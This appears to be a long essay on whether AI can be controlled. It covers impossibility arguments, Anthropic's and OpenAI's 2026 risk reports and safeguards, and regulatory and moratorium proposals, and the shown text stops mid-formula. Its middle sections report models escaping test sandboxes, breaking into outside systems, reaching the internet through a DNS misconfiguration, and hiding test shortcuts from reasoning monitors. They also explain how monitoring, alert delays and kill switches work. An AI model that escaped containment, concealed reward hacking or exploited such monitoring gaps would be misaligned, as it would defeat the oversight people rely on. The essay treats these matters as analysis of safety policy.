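The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy makes a broader case. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, asks how humanity could remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior intelligence, and concludes that it can't. He imagines a passenger telling a self-driving car to stop, and distinguishes four kinds of control by how the car responds:

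- Under explicit control, the car stops immediately, even in the middle of a motorway.
- Under implicit control, it stops at the first safe place.
- Under aligned control, it infers that the passenger probably wants a toilet and drives to the next rest stop.
- Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for an order. It stops at a gym because it thinks the passenger would benefit from a workout.

To show that explicit control is impossible, Yampolskiy gives the AI the order "Disobey!" If the AI obeys, it has disobeyed, and if it disobeys, it has also failed to follow the order. The logic is valid, but the order fails because no action would count as carrying it out. In their later survey *Impossibility Results in AI*, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) concede that the proof holds only "under degenerate conditions", covers only explicit control and applies to humans too. People would lose no useful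 control over an AI that pointed out the contradiction in this order and followed all other orders.

A more serious problem with obedience is that people give foolish and wicked orders. Under delegated control the AI can ignore such orders, but then people are no longer in charge. Yampolskiy regards implicit and aligned control as compromises that guarantee neither safety nor control. He says humanity is "either protected or respected, but not both", and compares people under a benevolent superintelligence to babies, who are better off with parents but don't run the household.

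This trade-off is real but needn't be so stark. A driver whose car has a speed limiter can't do 200 kilometres an hour but still chooses where to go. People could give up the power to order an AI to create a plague and keep nearly all their other powers. Someone would have to decide which orders to forbid, and might decide badly, but legislatures already make decisions like that. Yampolskiy himself claims only that people can't have both safety and control with "100% certainty".

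He thinks this is enough, because he counts partial safety as no safety when humanity's existence is at stake. Small failure rates can add up. If an AI made a million important decisions a day, each with a one in a billion chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of a catastrophe within a year would be about 31%. If the chance per decision were one in a trillion, the yearly chance would be about 0.04%. A proof that the risk can't be zero doesn't establish which of these situations we would be in, or whether the risk would keep falling.

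### The other impossibility results

Yampolskiy also draws on impossibility results from many other fields. Brcic and Yampolskiy sort these into five groups. The first, which includes Turing's, limits what anyone can deduce, and the second limits what anyone can learn from a finite amount of data. The chess player illustrates the third, in which different causes produce the same evidence. The fourth consists of trade-offs between desirable goals. An example is Arrow's theorem, which states that no ranked voting system can satisfy all of a short list of reasonable conditions. The fifth consists of problems that would take too long to solve.

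Many of these results are solid, but some of the most relevant to AI are not. Brcic and Yampolskiy classify the claim that people can't switch off an advanced AI as unproved except under limited assumptions. Other results are proven but too weak to show that superintelligence can't be controlled. Roger Conant and Ross Ashby showed in 1970 that the best and simplest regulator of a system must be a model of it, and Yampolskiy infers that people can't regulate a superintelligence because they can't model one. The later survey points out that the theorem covers only the best regulators, and a regulator that is merely good enough may not need such a model.

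Yampolskiy also argues that nobody can fully predict a superintelligence, because anyone who could foresee all its decisions would be just as intelligent. That sounds right, but control doesn't always require such detailed prediction. A beginner can't foresee a grandmaster's moves, but can safely predict that they will all be legal if an arbiter is watching. The survey similarly concedes that the argument doesn't rule out imperfect predictions that are precise enough to be useful.

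The survey concludes that the limits on deduction rule out 100% guarantees of security. That is much weaker than Yampolskiy's 2020 conclusion that no design for a controllable superintelligence exists. In the same paper, he says that we can make AI safer in proportion to our efforts, which is hard to reconcile with treating partial safety as worthless.

He also claims that "unrestricted intelligence can't be controlled and restricted intelligence can't outperform". The second half looks doubtful after the Riemann proof. An AI that could output only Lean proofs would be severely restricted but could still outperform every living mathematician. Yampolskiy himself suggests relying on collections of narrow AIs, which would be easier to control individually and might still be superhuman in some fields.

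His practical argument is harder to dismiss. He accepts that researchers could in theory avoid Rice's theorem by designing an AI with provable properties, but doubts that those who do so will build the first AGI. He notes that a leading AI conference attracted more than 10,000 people, while its safety workshop might have attracted 100. Even if safety researchers were ten times as productive as their colleagues, they would have only about a 9% chance of building AGI first.

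Workshop attendance is a poor way to estimate this, especially since the leading companies employ their own safety researchers. But Yampolskiy correctly expected that developers would not build their most capable systems from proven parts. Developers instead train these systems on huge amounts of data and rely on tests and monitoring to find out how they behave.

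## AI companies' safeguards in 2026

AI companies use the results of their tests and monitoring to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. They may well be right about the risk today. But the risk could be low because safeguards work or because the models can't do much harm yet, and only safeguards will still protect people once the models become more capable. We need to know which explanation is correct before we can treat a low risk as evidence that people can manage AI.

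### Anthropic's argument

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers misalignment, the automation of AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. The company rates the risk of catastrophe from misalignment as low and supports this rating with eight claims.

Anthropic first argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning that they are unlikely to be good at doing harm without anyone noticing. As for what the models are inclined to do, it expects little harm from the misalignment it already knows about or from hidden misalignment that appears only in particular situations. It thinks severe misalignment affecting everything a model did would very probably have been discovered. Its evidence includes experience with earlier models, a review of how it trained the current ones, and tests of their behaviour.

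Two more of Anthropic's claims concern safeguards such as monitoring and restricted access. The company says these would be likely to prevent a catastrophe if a model's misalignment were known or limited to certain situations, but only "somewhat likely" to do so if the misalignment were hidden and pervasive. The remaining claims are that the company has considered enough kinds of threat and that nobody is likely to have made a model misaligned on purpose.

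Anthropic is least confident in its safeguards in the worst case, where its argument depends mostly on the models being unable or unwilling to cause a catastrophe. The company lists several ways it could be wrong about that. Models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, and their abilities and inclinations may change suddenly as they get bigger. They may also recognise tests more often than it thinks, in which case good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of how they behave elsewhere.

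Anthropic's estimate of the risk from its models has risen. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged the risk from the company's summer 2025 models to be very low, though not fully negligible. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), the rating was still "very low" in February 2026 but rose to "low" in August, a change the company attributed to recent cybersecurity incidents.

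In those incidents, Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests of their hacking ability. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the outside partner that built the tests had mistakenly left them connected. In one case, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access and reached someone's personal information, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research*. Anthropic found no evidence that the models were pursuing their own goals or trying to evade oversight.

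Anthropic took a long time to find all the incidents. Its paper *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a search of about 141,000 transcripts found three. In August, staff discovered a set of transcripts that the search had missed, which included a fourth incident from January. They then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. The wider search is reassuring, but staff found the January break-in seven months after it happened, too late to do much to stop it.

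### METR's review

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, published an outside review of Anthropic's argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk had been low as of July. But they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to safeguards or alignment training.

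The reviewers also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. They had read an internal version of the report, and examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's report. The company also had the right to veto or redact the review, although it removed nothing and the conclusions didn't change. Reviewers in this position can find flaws in an argument more easily than they can establish how dangerous a model is, so their criticism of the argument is more reliable than their agreement that the risk was low.

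Their doubt about detection matters a lot. Suppose someone initially puts the chance that the risk is high at 20%. If Anthropic's methods would produce a verdict of "low" 90% of the time when the risk is low, but also 60% of the time when it is high, that verdict should lower the person's estimate only to about 14%.

Some rough numbers illustrate the difference between relying on safeguards and relying on a model's inability to cause harm. A misaligned model causes a catastrophe only if it is inclined to, it is able to, and the safeguards fail. If the chances of these are 10%, 1% and 50%, the overall risk is 0.05%. If the chance that the model is able rises to 50% and the others stay the same, the risk becomes 2.5%. To bring it back to 0.05%, the chance that the safeguards fail would have to drop from 50% to 1%. Nobody has measured these chances, but the example shows how much more reliable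 safeguards would have to be as models improve.

The companies also expect their safeguards to improve. OpenAI expects its models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. This may be the only way to keep up, since people can't review everything thousands of AI agents do, but it works only if the models doing it are trustworthy. In a filing to American regulators in October, Anthropic warned that misaligned models could undermine the research meant to keep their successors safe. According to IBTimes UK, Anthropic also disclosed in the filing that some models assigned to assess other models had themselves misbehaved, and that its monitoring doesn't cover every use of its models.

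### How long will the limits last?

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, saw one of these limits disappear within a year. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to take over the institute's small and weakly defended test network. On 1 December, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, the institute reported that two OpenAI models had taken over its hardest network in every completed run. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. The models ran without their usual safeguards, and nobody was defending the network, so the results don't show what an ordinary customer could do. But they do show that assurances based on what models can't do can quickly become outdated.

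Anthropic's worry is closer to a model quietly sabotaging the company that built it than to a model hacking a test network, but that ability seems to be growing as well. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, and Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* reviews the company's updated argument. Anthropic acknowledged that the new model's stronger covert capabilities weakened the evidence against hidden misalignment, but it kept the rating at "low" because it thought it had previously had more evidence than it needed.

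Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, tentatively agrees with the rating but worries about Anthropic's method of describing each model by how it differs from the last. An argument could survive this way long after it stopped being credible, because each change looks too small to overturn it. If ten releases in a row each raised the risk by a fifth, none of them would look alarming, but the tenth model would be about six times as dangerous as the one before the first.

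Something like this may have happened with the automation of AI research. Anthropic's warning threshold is progress at twice the pace it had before AI began to speed it up. In August the company said its models had not reached this threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz cites a later central estimate of 1.88 times the old pace, with a 95% range from 1.62 to 2.28, and complains that nobody could use such figures to rule out a doubling. The day after releasing Mythos 5.2, Anthropic disclosed that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

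A warning threshold is supposed to give people time to prepare. If measurements are too imprecise to show whether a company has crossed it, the company has to act well below the threshold or accept that it may find out late. Outsiders have even less to go on, because Anthropic redacted much of METR's work on the speed-up. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded that this makes the findings harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes his explanation that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave the public relying on the few people who have seen the evidence.

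### OpenAI's two pauses

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some of their safeguards reduced to measure their full ability. The models escaped from their isolated test environment and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that nobody had told the models to target Hugging Face.

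OpenAI immediately stopped its most advanced models from doing research that involved running code or using tools with possible internet access. It let this work resume case by case under tighter controls. Then, on 7 August, it concluded that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability defined in its safety policy. A model at this level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step.

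OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and gets rewards for good results. OpenAI also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. Many jobs involving Astra stayed paused until staff could move them to more secure systems.

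OpenAI's policy commits it to "halt further development" at the Critical level until it has specified suitable safeguards and security standards. Fortune (2026) points out that this commitment is voluntary, although European law requires the leading companies to have a policy of this kind. OpenAI also writes the standards that allow development to continue. In September, its *Path to Astra* confirmed Astra's Critical rating and set out the stronger safeguards the company would use for the model's release.

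In August, OpenAI strengthened the isolation of its research systems so that a single breach would not give a model internet access. For models above a certain level of ability, it also extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations that used tools. Simple detectors check the model's internal activity as it produces each small piece of text, and pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

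About a month later, on 20 September, a research model still in training gained limited internet access anyway, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report. It exploited a mistake in the settings for DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

The company was still rebuilding its systems at the time, so this isn't a fair test of the finished design. But it illustrates a general problem with isolation, which fails if the defenders leave even one route open to the model.

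OpenAI has since changed its approach again. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, says that the company's frontier training now runs with no live internet access. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI built this control into the servers that run the models, so it doesn't depend on each research project having its own off switch. Training also stops automatically if the monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), from the Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞.

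The pauses are evidence that an AI company may stop while its rivals carry on. OpenAI paused twice in two months. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Anthropic delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks, a decision Anthropic says was unrelated to any security incident. But these interruptions were short, and each company could then return to the same race. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI now cites the competitive disadvantage of its September pause as a reason for common standards across the industry. A two-year pause would put a company at a far greater disadvantage than an 11-day one, and we have no example of a company choosing that.

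The delay before somebody gives the order matters more than the 35 seconds that follow it. Under the targets OpenAI announced in August, staff should get an alert within 30 minutes after the monitoring system detects something worrying. In the most serious cases, they are then expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. A model could therefore have an hour to act. The automatic stop removes this delay for internet access, but not for subtler actions such as planting a flaw in the company's code. Switching off OpenAI's servers also wouldn't stop a copy of the model running on someone else's.

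All of this depends on the monitoring detecting the problem. METR reported in October that outside testers had found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal AI agents, and OpenAI has since widened the coverage.

### Safety cases

OpenAI has also started asking for a written argument, called a safety case, before it goes ahead. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Other industries with dangerous equipment already use them. Whoever writes one breaks a broad claim like "this training run is safe" into smaller ones, such as "the model can't reach the internet" and "we would notice if it tried", and gives evidence for each. A reviewer can then challenge any step in the argument. The theorems showing that no checker can be perfect don't rule out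 safety cases, because a safety case only has to show that the risk is acceptable.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes that companies should have to produce this kind of documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. But it calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings new complexity. Aircraft engineers can draw on decades of flights by similar aircraft, while an AI company has to make its argument about a model that differs from all previous ones in the respect that makes it dangerous.

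Anthropic's eight claims already look much like a safety case, though METR's assessment of them suggests that much work remains. METR could identify the weak parts because Anthropic had written the claims down.

### How a remedy can hide the problem

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and companies monitor this text for signs of misbehavior. When a model is going to cheat on a test, its reasoning often includes the plan. The model might write that it can't fix a program and will instead rewrite the test so that the broken program passes.

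An obvious remedy is to penalise such reasoning during training, which Google did by accident in one training run. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, published in October 2026, reports that a penalty meant for taking shortcuts was applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

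A model can learn to leave shortcuts out of its written reasoning without any wish to deceive. It tries a task many times, and training strengthens whatever earns the most reward. If training penalizes reasoning that reveals a shortcut, the model can avoid the penalty either by doing the task honestly, which may be difficult, or by taking the shortcut without mentioning it. Attempts that hide the shortcut still earn the reward for a passing answer, so training makes them more common.

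This is worse than a remedy that simply fails, because it also makes the failure harder to detect. For example, a model might take 100 shortcuts and mention 90 of them before training, then take 80 and mention 30 afterwards. Staff who count only the shortcuts it mentions would see a fall of two-thirds, when the real fall is a fifth. The number they miss would rise from 10 to 50.

Google presents the accident as an example of why it doesn't normally penalise what its models write in their reasoning. That restraint helps, but it takes discipline, because a company that sees its model planning to cheat has to fix the behaviour without penalising the reasoning that revealed it. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic too had exposed its models' reasoning to pressure from grading "quite a lot". OpenAI's automated investigators also read the models' reasoning where it is available,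 so they would be less useful if training taught models to leave things out.

We can't infer from one accident in one training run how often this happens. The model involved was taking shortcuts in its tasks, which is much less serious than plotting a catastrophe. Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in separate tests designed to tempt it. But the accident does show that a fall in visible misbehaviour isn't reliable evidence of a fall in total misbehaviour unless the company has some independent way of finding what it missed.

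### The climb to Armageddon

The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Josh Dever and John Hawthorne have a more general worry about safeguards. In *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* (2024), they compare AI development to a climber who is bound to fall sooner or later. Better equipment lets the climber get higher first, and so makes the fall worse. Their argument has three assumptions:

1. AI systems will eventually fail in a harmful way, whatever people do.
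2. The more powerful a system is when it fails, the more harm it can be expected to do.
3. Safety measures tend to let systems become more powerful before they fail.

If all three are true, safety measures that postpone failure do more harm than good. Suppose a failure at today's level of power would kill 1,000 people and a failure at a higher level would kill a million. Without safeguards, there is an 80% chance of failure at the lower level and a 20% chance of failure at the higher one. The expected number of deaths is 0.8 × 1,000 + 0.2 × 1,000,000, or 200,800. If safeguards reverse those chances to 20% and 80%, the expected number rises to 800,200, about four times as many.

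The third assumption fits how companies behave. OpenAI's policy makes adequate safeguards the condition for continuing with a Critical model, so better safeguards lead fairly directly to more powerful systems. Safeguards can also slow development, as the 20% computing cost and the two pauses did, but companies accept this so that they can continue.

The first assumption is much more doubtful. In the example, safeguards would be worth having if they gave more than about a 75% chance of never failing, which is demanding but short of perfection. Even over an unlimited future, disaster isn't certain if the risk falls fast enough. Defenders of the argument can reply that fallible people must design and run every safeguard, and this year's escapes give them some support. But the escapes show only that present safeguards sometimes fail, not that a catastrophic failure is inevitable.

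Another reply is that some safeguards reduce the harm from a failure even if they can't prevent it. These include a quick way to shut a model down and better defences for hospitals and power grids. In the example, such safeguards would again be worth having if they cut the deaths from a higher-level failure from a million to below about 250,000. This reply is less convincing for a superintelligence, because a system that could defeat the safeguards meant to prevent failure might also defeat those meant to limit the harm.

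The argument also seems to depend on a small early disaster preventing a larger one. A small disaster could do this by frightening people into giving up the technology, or at least by teaching them enough to avoid the larger one. But OpenAI's models broke out in July, and its most capable models were back in training by October. If developers always recovered from a small disaster and went on to cause the large one, the expected number of deaths from the large one would be about a million with or without safeguards. Leaving out the safeguards would only add the harm from the small disaster.

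Small failures can still be useful. The break-in at Hugging Face led OpenAI to isolate its systems better and monitor far more of its training. Discovering the same weaknesses with a stronger model would have been much worse. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne's argument therefore applies most strongly to a safeguard that removes the early, visible failures but leaves their cause in place. Google's accidental penalty had this effect on many of the shortcuts its model had been admitting to.

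## Government limits and a possible moratorium on superintelligence

OpenAI and Anthropic paused their training this year and decided for themselves when to resume. A government can also stop a company that wants to continue, as the US Commerce Department did to Anthropic in June 2026, using laws meant to keep sensitive technology away from foreign adversaries.

### The June withdrawal

On Friday 12 June the department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5, its most powerful public model, and Mythos 5, a restricted counterpart. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. According to Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, the company reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply. It had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models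 for everyone.

Researchers at Amazon had reportedly found a way around the safeguards that stop Fable from helping hackers. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the technique as asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company said the flaws in the demonstration were minor and already known, and that rival models could find them too. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made the same point in an open letter. An unnamed White House official told Politico that the government had turned to export controls only after hours of pleading with the company to cooperate.

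The order took the form of an "is-informed" letter, in which the department privately tells a company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Such letters are fairly common for sales of chip-making equipment to China, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains. This one cited a 2018 law that lets the department put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation that lets it require a licence when a product might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

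Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) considers this use of the rules unprecedented. The department had never before required a licence for every foreigner in the world on these grounds. It also treated using a model over the internet as an export, although it had published advice in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely isn't one. Congress is considering a bill that would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department may not have had that power in June. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada has sued to overturn the order.

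Anthropic restored Fable worldwide on 1 July, after 19 days. As part of a settlement, it agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Mythos 5 remained available only to approved American organisations. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the settlement a fragile truce.

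### A voluntary framework

Ten days before the shutdown, President Trump had signed an executive order that took a much gentler approach. Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) directs officials to develop a classified test of hacking ability and lets the head of the National Security Agency decide which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order states that nothing in this scheme authorises mandatory licensing.

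After the shutdown, companies had a strong reason to volunteer. At the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners on 26 June, and it waited for approval before a broad launch in July. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the scheme is now voluntary in name only. Officials finished the framework in early August, but the White House said it would keep the framework secret (De Mooy, 2026, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*). It was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) pointed out that outsiders didn't know which models it covered.

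The June order showed that a government can take a product used by hundreds of millions of people offline in one evening, which is evidence against the view that nobody can stop AI companies. But the order worked because a single American company ran the models on servers it controlled and obeyed. If Anthropic had published the models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), it could not have taken them back. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, says that developers lose control once weights are published. The order also restricted two finished models and didn't stop Anthropic from training new ones.

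The government also did not show that it could tell when a shutdown was necessary. If Anthropic is right, officials recalled a model over a weakness that competing models shared, and the same standard would stop nearly every new release. Outsiders can't judge this claim because the government published neither its evidence nor its criteria. The Atlantic Council article proposes requiring officials to send Congress a written finding of broad, ongoing harm within 48 hours, and letting an emergency order expire after 30 days unless they present new evidence.

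Rules like these would also reduce the danger of government abuse. The Center for American Progress worries that a president could hold back one company's model and approve a rival's because his family had invested in the rival. Even an honest government could discourage companies from reporting problems if it used their reports to shut them down.

### Seven proposals

The June order was improvised, but several people have proposed more systematic limits, some before it and some since. The physicist Anthony Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he proposes caps on the computing power used both to train AI and to run it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main bills on frontier AI in Congress. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to outlaw superintelligence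 (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026).

Yudkowsky's colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted the kind of treaty that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls for. In November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits among themselves.

| Proposal | What it would limit | Who would enforce it | How they would detect a breach |
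|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre's caps | Computing used to train and run AI | Governments, later under international agreements | Records of computing use and controls built into chips |
| FRONTIER Act | Dangerous models, but with no binding federal safety standards | US Commerce Department | Independent reviewers |
| MONITOR Act | Release of advanced models without approval | US Commerce Department | Independent reviewers |
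| SAFE AI Act | Unsafe models and the pace of development | US Commerce Department | Government evaluators inside companies |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits | US government, with a new Department of Artificial Intelligence | Evidence that a system has a banned trait |
| Draft treaty | Large training runs and some AI research | Member states | Chip registers and inspections |
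| Altman and Brockman's limits | How far AI exceeds human ability | AI companies, by agreement | Scores on a shared measure |

### Counting chips

Limits on computing power are attractive because it is hard to hide. Training a leading model takes huge numbers of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make. Frontier models need scarce and expensive ingredients, unlike Bostrom's easy bomb, which was frightening because its ingredients were everywhere. Aguirre would have chipmakers build the caps into the hardware, as phone makers do with security features. He would also hold developers strictly liable for harm from systems that are highly autonomous, general and intelligent all at once.

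The draft treaty, published in November 2025, would forbid training runs that use more than 10^24 calculations, about a twentieth of the usual estimate for training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need monitoring. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a powerful Nvidia chip from 2022, would have to keep them in a registered facility. Sixteen H100s running at 40% of their top speed would take about five years to reach the upper threshold, so someone with a small unregistered cluster couldn't easily break the ban, though they could reach the monitoring threshold in under three weeks.

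Better algorithms gradually weaken any fixed cap on computing. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing needed for a given level of language ability halves about every eight months. At that rate, after three years a model within the cap could match one that now needs about 23 times as much computing. The treaty's drafters therefore also want to restrict research on more efficient methods. Inspectors would find such research much harder to detect than a data centre, and policing researchers would raise some of the same worries as Bostrom's surveillance network.

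### What Congress is considering

The revised FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, is the least demanding of the three main bills. The original version, which Trahan introduced with the Republican Jay Obernolte in July, would have let the Commerce Secretary suspend a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), that version was part of a package that would have overridden some state AI laws for at least three years. None of the three current bills would override stronger state laws.

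Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues point out that this would put the administration's current practice into law. Trump had backed voluntary safety principles that he called "morally binding", but Schiff doesn't trust companies to restrain themselves. MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight* quotes Schiff's reply that there is "just too much profit motive".

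The SAFE AI Act, which three members of the House outlined on 19 November, goes further (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Evaluators would test models before a company used them, even internally. This matters because a model can do harm before its release, as OpenAI's did in July. The government could also limit how fast a company's models improve and require a certain amount of human oversight. These powers could in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

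The bill's main weakness is its timetable. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halt orders almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to start. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, they would begin in mid-2028. This year, AI models progressed from taking over the UK AI Security Institute's weakest test network to taking over its hardest in only eight months.

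A summary of Sanders and Casar's bill defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities", or that could dominate humans. Matching human performance is a much lower threshold than far exceeding the best humans, and the magazine *Reason* complained in November that the bill would criminalise today's AI. But with a higher threshold, officials might not learn that a company had crossed it until the superintelligence existed. The bill lists "precursor" traits to try to catch such systems earlier. Casar has since called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress.

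### Limiting perplexity

Altman and Brockman would let companies pass each agreed limit once they showed that their safeguards were adequate, and raise the limits over time. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that they suggest measuring ability by perplexity, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

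Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Before each word in a passage, the model gives a probability to every word that might come next. If it gives the correct word a probability of 1/4 every time, its perplexity is 4, as if it were always choosing among four equally likely words. Perplexity is the geometric mean of 1/*p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each correct word. Lower scores are better, and a perfect predictor would score 1. A limit might therefore forbid companies to go below 3 on an agreed set of texts until they had met certain safety conditions.

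The measure takes few resources and gives a single number, which makes an agreement easier to write, but it is less clear how that number relates to human ability. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that people were worse than even quite small language models at predicting the next word, though those models were hardly superhuman in any other important way. The companies would therefore still have to decide which scores were dangerous.

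Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, responded on 4 December in the company's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own scores and offered to collaborate, but he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable. For instance, reinforcement learning can teach a model to complete long tasks without making it any better at predicting ordinary text. Kaplan therefore thinks a limit on perplexity would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. He also thinks companies could easily game the measure, for example by training a model to be slightly worse at predicting the agreed texts while leaving its other abilities intact.

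These objections are strong enough to rule out perplexity as the only limit, because a company could comply with it while its models became far more dangerous. A perplexity limit could still be useful alongside computing caps and direct tests of dangerous abilities, since a company would find it harder to cheat on all three at once.

### Would a state choose to pause?

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to argue that racing to build superintelligence is not always a country's best choice. Critics of a moratorium often say that no great power would accept one, because each does better by racing whatever the other does. On their view, if the United States stops and China doesn't, China wins. Aguirre is a co-author of the paper, so the team has a side in the debate, but anyone can check the mathematics.

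Two states each decide whether to race or pause. One of them eventually builds superintelligence, and each state's payoff depends on how that turns out:

- A state that wins safely gets 1.
- A state whose rival wins safely gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. If *W* is 1, the loser gets nothing.
- If the winner loses control of its AI, both states get −*C*.

A state that wins after racing has a 15% chance of losing control, while one that wins after pausing has none. But pausing makes a state less likely to win. Suppose the rivals are equally capable and *W* is 1. If both make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one races, its chance rises to about 82% when the states are fairly certain how capability translates into victory (uncertainty, *σ*, of 0.1).

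If *C* is 1, a state that races against a pausing rival has an expected payoff of 0.82 × (0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 1), or about 0.57. The table compares this with the other possibilities, and with a world in which losing control is three times as bad.

| What the two states do | Our payoff if *C* = 1 | Our payoff if *C* = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| We race, they pause | 0.57 | 0.33 |
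| We pause, they race | 0.06 | −0.19 |
| Both race | 0.275 | −0.025 |

When *C* is 1, the critics are right. Each state does better by racing, whether its rival pauses (0.57 against 0.50) or races (0.275 against 0.06). Both therefore race and get 0.275 each, less than the 0.50 each would get if both paused.

When *C* is 3, each state does better to pause if its rival pauses and to race if its rival races. A joint pause and a joint race are therefore both stable, and which one happens depends on what each state expects the other to do.

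The general condition for pausing when the rival pauses is

*C* ≥ *W* × (1 − *P*) × (1 − e^−*B*) / (1 − *s*) − 1

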